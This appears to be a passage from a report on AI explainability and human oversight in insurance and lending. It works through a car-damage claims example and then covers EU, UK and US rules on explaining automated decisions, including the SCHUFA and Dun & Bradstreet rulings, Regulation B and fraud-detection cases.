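The insurer can make the system easier to explain before adding any measures to compensate. It can limit the network to identifying damaged parts and classifying each as needing repair or replacement, and have ordinary software calculate the cost from a price list. The customer then receives an itemised estimate that lists, for example, a new front bumper and fresh paint on the left wing. Anyone can check the listed damage by looking at the car, even though nobody can explain how the network recognised it.

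The supervisor now asks for evidence on each measure. In the table, a serious underestimate is one at least £300 below the proper cost of the repair.

| Measure | Evidence the supervisor asks for | What the insurer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Serious underestimates by the network and by assessors on the same cars | 3% for the network, 3.5% for assessors |
| Data management | Error rates by age and make of car and by source of photograph | 7.5% for cars over 12 years old, 2.5% for the rest |
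| Review above £2,000 | Share of errors that assessors correct, and of correct estimates that they spoil | They correct 150 of 200 serious underestimates and spoil very few estimates |
| Itemised estimates | How often garages and customers dispute them | Garages dispute most underestimates on cars they repair |
| Circuit breaker and fallback | Results of a day with the network switched off | Staff could handle a quarter of the claims |

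Each row except the last looks acceptable, but together the rows show a problem with the review of large claims. The network makes 1,200 serious underestimates a year, and assessors see only 200 of them. The other 1,000 fall below the review threshold because the insurer applies it to the network's own estimate. If the network values a £3,500 repair at £1,200, no assessor sees it. Assessors correct three-quarters of the underestimates they see, which is only one in eight of the total.

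The threshold protects the insurer's money, since nobody can receive more than £2,000 without a review. But it works badly for customers, because the lower the estimate, the less likely someone is to check it.

Garages make up for much of this. They see the car itself, often with the damaged panels off, and they earn more if they find more damage, so they don't share the network's weaknesses or the insurer's incentives. After the assessors' corrections, 1,050 serious underestimates remain. Suppose that 80% of these customers (840) have their cars repaired, and that garages successfully dispute 800 of their estimates. That leaves 250 errors, of which 210 affect customers who took the money without having the car repaired.

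Whether 250 is acceptable depends on how many serious underestimates would remain without the network. If assessors estimated every claim from photographs, they would make 1,400, and about 330 would remain after garages disputed them at the same rate. So the insurer's system as a whole does better with the network than without it. French rules for new railways and metros use a similar test, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. Such a test lets supervisors compare measures by how many errors each one removes from the total.

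But a total can hide worse results for one group. The network makes 300 serious underestimates on the 4,000 claims for older cars, where assessors would make 140. The vendor probably trained it on photographs from garages that mostly repair newer cars. People with older cars are also likely to have less money to cover a shortfall. If the insurer sends these claims to assessors until the vendor has better data, the total number of serious underestimates falls from 1,200 to 1,040 before any corrections.

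The supervisor should also ask about errors that nobody would report. Neither customers nor garages will complain about an estimate that is too high. If the insurer inspects a random 600 of the 30,000 small claims in person each year, it should find overpayments and some faked photographs. It should also find about 20 serious underestimates, give or take nine, which is enough to notice if the true number has doubled.

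The fallback is the weakest part. The insurer gets 160 claims on each of its 250 working days a year, and an assessor can handle about 20 a day. Two assessors are enough for the large claims, but the insurer would need eight if it switched the network off. Unless it has a contract with an outside firm for the other six, using the circuit breaker would mostly create a backlog of claims.

The supervisor could reasonably accept the network for cars up to 12 years old, on condition that the insurer inspects random claims, arranges outside assessors and offers a free garage quote to customers who want cash instead of a repair. If the insurer had relied only on reviewing claims over £2,000, the supervisor should have refused, however good the assessors were.

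This kind of counting works because the repair eventually shows what the damage was. A lender can't do the same for the applicants it turns away, because it doesn't find out whether they would have repaid. Even for cars, a £300 shortfall counts as the same harm to everyone, and someone still has to judge whether that is fair.

### What insurers and supervisors do in practice

About half of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers were already using AI, according to a 2024 report cited in EIOPA's *Impact Assessment Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025). Another 30% of non-life insurers and 39% of life insurers expected to start. According to Mondaq, Ireland's central bank found in 2026 that about 85% of the insurers it surveyed used AI to some degree, mostly not autonomously. Many are setting up registers of their AI uses, which a supervisor needs before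 it can ask about a particular use.

Generative AI has spread quickly. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) covers 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds use it, though most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. XBRL International's *Insurers moving fast on GenAI with guardrails in place* (2026) reports that they use it mainly for internal work, such as extracting data from documents and supporting underwriters, and that strong human oversight is the norm.

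GRC Report's *EIOPA Survey Highlights Rapid but Measured Generative AI Adoption* adds that nearly half of the insurers have a dedicated AI policy, almost double the share in 2023. If this figure and the one for generative AI use describe the same firms, at least one insurer in seven uses generative AI without a dedicated AI policy, although its general risk policies may cover that use.

These surveys rely on what firms report about themselves, and the published figures count uses and policies, not the errors that reviewers catch. Oversight is also easy in a proof of concept, because a few interested people check a small number of outputs. It may be much harder at the same firm when a clerk has to approve 200 summaries a day.

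The insurer's own staff will do most of the joint assessments, so savings targets could influence these too. In a note on EIOPA's Opinion, the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) suggests actuaries as a counterweight because they must follow their professional bodies' codes of conduct and face disciplinary oversight. The association has an interest in saying so, but someone who could lose a professional qualification does have a reason to resist pressure from the claims department. EIOPA already makes actuaries responsible for controls on the AI systems that fall within their duties, such as those used to calculate reserves.

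EIOPA will review how national supervisors work in this area from August 2027, two years after the Opinion and about four months before the AI Act's rules for life and health insurance apply. It also plans more detailed analyses of specific AI systems (EIOPA, 2025). In September 2026 it published a draft work programme for 2027 to 2029. In Legal 500's *EIOPA’s 2027 Supervisory Reset* (2026), which analyses the programme, PwC's lawyers expect AI to move from policy discussion towards practical convergence among supervisors. They also expect EIOPA to put off lower-impact work because its budget isn't growing as fast as its duties.

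The review will examine supervisors, not insurers. EIOPA could learn a lot by sending every national supervisor the same file, such as the one on car damage, and comparing their verdicts. Some would probably accept the checks on claims over £2,000 as sufficient human oversight, while others would ask who checks smaller claims.

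## Where the law requires an explanation whatever other measures exist

Supervisors can judge the car-damage insurer by how many of its customers it underpays. But an underpaid customer, or a borrower rejected by a bank, often also wants to know why. In many cases the law entitles them to an explanation, however good the firm's overall record is.

Other measures can find errors without an explanation, but they don't help the person affected to understand a decision or argue against it. Suppose a lender cuts wrongful refusals from 500 a year to 100 by improving its data and reviews. The 100 people still wrongly refused know no more than before about what to dispute.

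### Credit scores under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under Article 22, a firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

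The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) had to determine who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores. It refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it called a trade secret, and said its clients make the actual decisions.

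The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. Under any other reading, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

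A similar gap could arise within a single firm if a clerk approves whatever the model recommends. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), the 2017 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities address this by requiring human involvement to be more than "a token review". The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* advises firms to check that the reviewer has enough information, authority and ability to depart from the system's recommendation. A firm can easily grant authority, but it is harder to give the reviewer enough information when nobody can explain the model.

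### What the explanation has to contain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good.

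An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should give the woman it had scored the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. In the expert's view, it should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check her own.

The CJEU agreed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", but held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to provide one. However complex the calculation, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used.

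Where the law requires an explanation, other measures can't make up for low explainability. A firm asked for an explanation can't describe its human reviewers or data checks instead, and it can't use its model's complexity as an excuse.

The ruling doesn't ban opaque models. The judges suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can produce one even for a neural network by running the model again with different figures. A SHAP chart is riskier because its weights depend on a reference applicant whom the lender chose, which makes it hard to argue that the chart describes the procedure "actually applied".

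Counterfactuals are much harder to produce for a language model that has read a 60-page claim file. The insurer could change one fact at a time and run the file again, but there are too many facts to test them all, and the answers can vary between runs. The model's written reasoning is no more reliable as an explanation.

The CJEU also limited the trade secret defence. A firm that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The contract clauses and audits that EIOPA accepts when a vendor withholds information may satisfy an insurance supervisor, but an insurer that owes a customer an explanation under Article 15 would still need to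 be able to give the authority or court the information.

### SCHUFA after the rulings

In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the two judgments to the cases of four people who had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores. SCHUFA won the appeals because the lower court in Dresden had not established whether the scores had decided any contract. But *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that if a score did decide a contract, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It can't refuse just by calling the method a business secret. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) adds that the judges found SCHUFA's answers from 2023 insufficient.

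The case shows how hard the right can be to use, since a refused borrower rarely knows how a bank uses scores. Some courts took a narrow view. One in Nuremberg held in 2025 that an agency's score isn't an automated decision if the recipient treats it as only one criterion among others (Gesetze Bayern, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar*, 2025). The Federal Court of Justice made proof easier by presuming that the score was decisive if someone can show that SCHUFA sent it and that a refusal followed soon afterwards (Berliner Zeitung, *Schufa-Urteil*, 2026). SCHUFA can still rebut this presumption (*Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*, 2026).

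Rijo also notes that the judges doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. A person could therefore see a score that no lender used and have no right under the GDPR to learn how SCHUFA calculated it. A German law that applies from 20 November 2026 removes much of this problem by requiring SCHUFA to explain its calculations transparently, whether or not the person has lost a contract.

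In March 2026, SCHUFA replaced a score built from about 250 data attributes with one that awards points on 12 criteria, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* (2026). Consumers can add up the points themselves, so the new score needs little further explanation. SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people, and explaining an opaque score to everyone who asked would have been a large and permanent task.

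In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and sending one complainant's scores for automated decisions unless the complainant consents (datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*).

### Explanations when a person makes the decision

The GDPR right applies to decisions that are solely automated or that draw strongly on an automated score. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further by covering decisions that a firm bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, even if a person makes the final decision. Someone who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide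 the same right.

Refused borrowers probably can't rely on the right to an explanation in Article 86 until 2 December 2027. On a strict reading, the chapter containing Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus postponed both the main rules for those systems and the rules that classify them as high-risk until December 2027.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer credit must normally notify them within 30 days. The lender must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the consumer that they can ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant fell short of the required score or didn't meet internal standards. These duties apply whether the lender relied on a neural network, a table of points or a manager's judgment.

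This rule would help the applicant whose debt a clerk had mistyped. A letter giving "debt too high for your income" as the reason would show the applicant where to look for the error, even if every reviewer and range check had missed it.

But lenders have some choice over which reasons to list. For scoring systems that award points for each factor, the official commentary on Regulation B accepts at least two methods of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. This is similar to the SHAP example, where using a different reference applicant changed the main reason for a refusal from income to debt. The commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so in a model with a hundred inputs, the choice of comparison could determine whether the letter mentions a factor.

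The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers Regulation B, addressed opaque models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender can't excuse itself because its technology is too complicated to understand, a view the CJEU later shared. In 2023 it warned lenders against just ticking the nearest reason on a sample form. For example, a lender that cuts a credit limit because of how someone spends money would probably have to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history". The Bureau can easily withdraw such guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. But the duty to give specific reasons would remain, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, and consumers can sue under both.

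Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions. Rijo reports that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR from 5 February 2026. Firms may now automate significant decisions, though stricter conditions apply to those involving special category data, such as health data. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

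These safeguards apply when a decision is made without "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, a firm has to consider, among other things, how far it relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal data. A bank whose staff look at little except a score will therefore struggle to show that their involvement is meaningful. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. British courts may take the CJEU's 2025 judgment into account but don't have to follow it, so a borrower in London may not get as full an explanation as one in Vienna.

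Under California's rules, which apply from January 2027, a person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

### The supervisors' own limits

The insurance supervisors who let firms make up for low explainability also expect firms to explain decisions to customers. IAIS writes in paragraph 92 that insurers remain accountable for appropriately explaining decisions that affect consumers, "regardless of the tools or models used". EIOPA expects insurers to explain an AI system's influence to customers who ask. It says so in paragraph 3.28 of its Opinion, immediately after one of the two paragraphs that allow other measures to compensate.

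EIOPA's two expectations are fairly easy to reconcile, because an insurer can say what influence a system had without knowing how it works inside. For a small damage claim, the insurer might say that software identified the damaged parts from the photographs, that the cost came from a price list and that no assessor looked at the claim. The customer then knows what to dispute and with whom.

Where the risk is high, IAIS also wants meaningful explanations of the factors that determined the outcome of a claim or complaint, so that people can challenge it. It suggests more explainable systems as a way to provide them. An insurer could meet this expectation with an opaque component if it can explain the decision as a whole, as the itemised repair estimate does. A language model that reads a file and recommends refusing the claim doesn't provide such an explanation, unless someone can state the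 grounds without relying on the model's account of them.

The permission to compensate for low explainability is therefore best read as applying to explanations of the model but not to explanations of individual decisions. Neither body puts it this way, and IAIS's examples are less strict than this reading. Its sample explanation for an insurance price attributes 40% of the influence to driving history, 30% to vehicle type and 20% to location. Customers can't tell from this whether their driving history raised or lowered the price, or what they could change.

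### A reviewer who decides afresh

Human oversight is most convincing as a substitute for explainability when a reviewer ignores the score, decides the case from the file and writes down their own reasons. The applicant then receives the real reasons for the decision. Whether the firm must still provide an explanation depends on the law.

| Rule | Does a duty to explain remain if a person decides? |
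|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Only if that person draws strongly on an automated score or merely signs off the result |
| UK rules since February 2026 | Only if the person's involvement isn't meaningful |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, if the person bases the decision on the system's output |
| US Regulation B | Yes, for every refusal of credit |
| EIOPA, paragraph 3.28 | Yes, if the AI influenced a decision with a material impact |
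| IAIS, paragraph 92 | Yes |

A reviewer who makes a fresh decision can meet all of these duties, because they can say what they decided and why. But it is hard to tell such a reviewer from one who follows the score and then finds reasons to support it.

Suppose a lender's reviewers agree with the model in 98% of cases. To find out why, the lender could hide the score for a random sample of files. If agreement stays at about 97%, the reviewers are probably reaching the same conclusions on their own. If it drops to 85%, the score was changing the outcome in about 13 files in every 100. The reviewers' written reasons in those cases may be sensible and even true of the applicant, but they are post hoc and don't explain why the applicant was refused. The experiments on automation bias suggest that such a drop is quite likely.

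Such a test would be useful to a German lender. If its reviewers nearly always follow a low score, a court could easily conclude that the score is decisive, and the new presumption makes that even easier. Figures from files reviewed with the score hidden would be good evidence against that conclusion.

The commentary on Regulation B addresses lenders that use both a scoring system and human judgment. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons the lender gives must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passes and a person then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what that person considered. So a lender can't let an opaque model refuse someone and then have an employee look through the file for a reason to put in the refusal letter.

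Deciding cases afresh also takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes a file, a lender that refuses 3,000 applicants a day would need 63 reviewers to reconsider them all, but only three or four if one in twenty of them appealed.

Appeals alone don't satisfy the GDPR, however. The CJEU reasoned that people need to understand the grounds for an automated decision before they can comment on it or contest it. Where the law requires reasons from the start, a lender has three options: reviewing every refusal properly, producing accurate reasons from the model, or using a model that people can understand.

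### Fraud detection

A right to an explanation is hardest to apply to fraud detection, because explanations can help fraudsters avoid being caught. If an insurer told customers that it investigates claims made within 14 days of buying a policy, fraudsters would wait longer to claim. IAIS accepts that insurers may not be able to give customers detailed information about fraud detection. The AI Act's high-risk entry for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so people flagged by these systems can't rely on that entry to get an explanation under Article 86.

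The GDPR allows exceptions to the duty to explain, but not a general practice of withholding explanations. Under its recitals, which guide the interpretation of the law, a law may authorise automated decisions for monitoring fraud and tax evasion, but there should still be safeguards, including an explanation. To protect others, Article 23 lets national law restrict people's rights if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The CJEU's approach to trade secrets would also suit fraud rules that a firm wants to keep secret. The firm would show the rules to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much the person may know.

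In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022 Uber had suspended drivers whom its systems flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares, but that suspicion did not protect it from the fine. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that drivers lost their income "from one moment to the next". Uber replied that such suspensions were usually brief and that it didn't permanently deactivate these accounts without human review, and it will appeal.

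An insurer can often keep its method secret and still tell the customer what it suspects. Suppose its software flags a claim because of the timing and some features of the photographs, and an investigator then finds rust in the dent. The insurer can refuse the claim because the rust shows that the damage is older than the accident. An honest customer can dispute this, perhaps with a dated photograph of the car. A fraudster learns only that rust looks suspicious, which they could have guessed. The flag needs no detailed explanation as long as it leads only to an investigation.

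IAIS's sample message for a flagged claim refers to the timing and nature of the incident, which "matched patterns requiring additional verification". That is acceptable while the insurer is still checking, but it would be useless as the reason for a refusal, because the claimant can't rebut a pattern they haven't seen. The Dutch parents were in a similar position when officials refused to tell them what was wrong with their applications.

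The dispute with Uber is partly about what happens between the score and the end of the human review. A score that only starts an investigation can still cost someone money if the firm stops payments or closes an account in the meantime. A week's suspension is serious for a driver who lives on the fares, and human review at the end doesn't make up for it. A firm that wants to keep its fraud rules secret should have a person confirm the suspicion before it stops payments, or limit the suspension to a few days.

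The law sometimes forbids an explanation. A bank that reports a customer to the authorities for suspected money laundering generally may not tell the customer about the report. The authorities see the bank's grounds and can check them, but an honest customer may spend weeks asking why a payment hasn't gone through.
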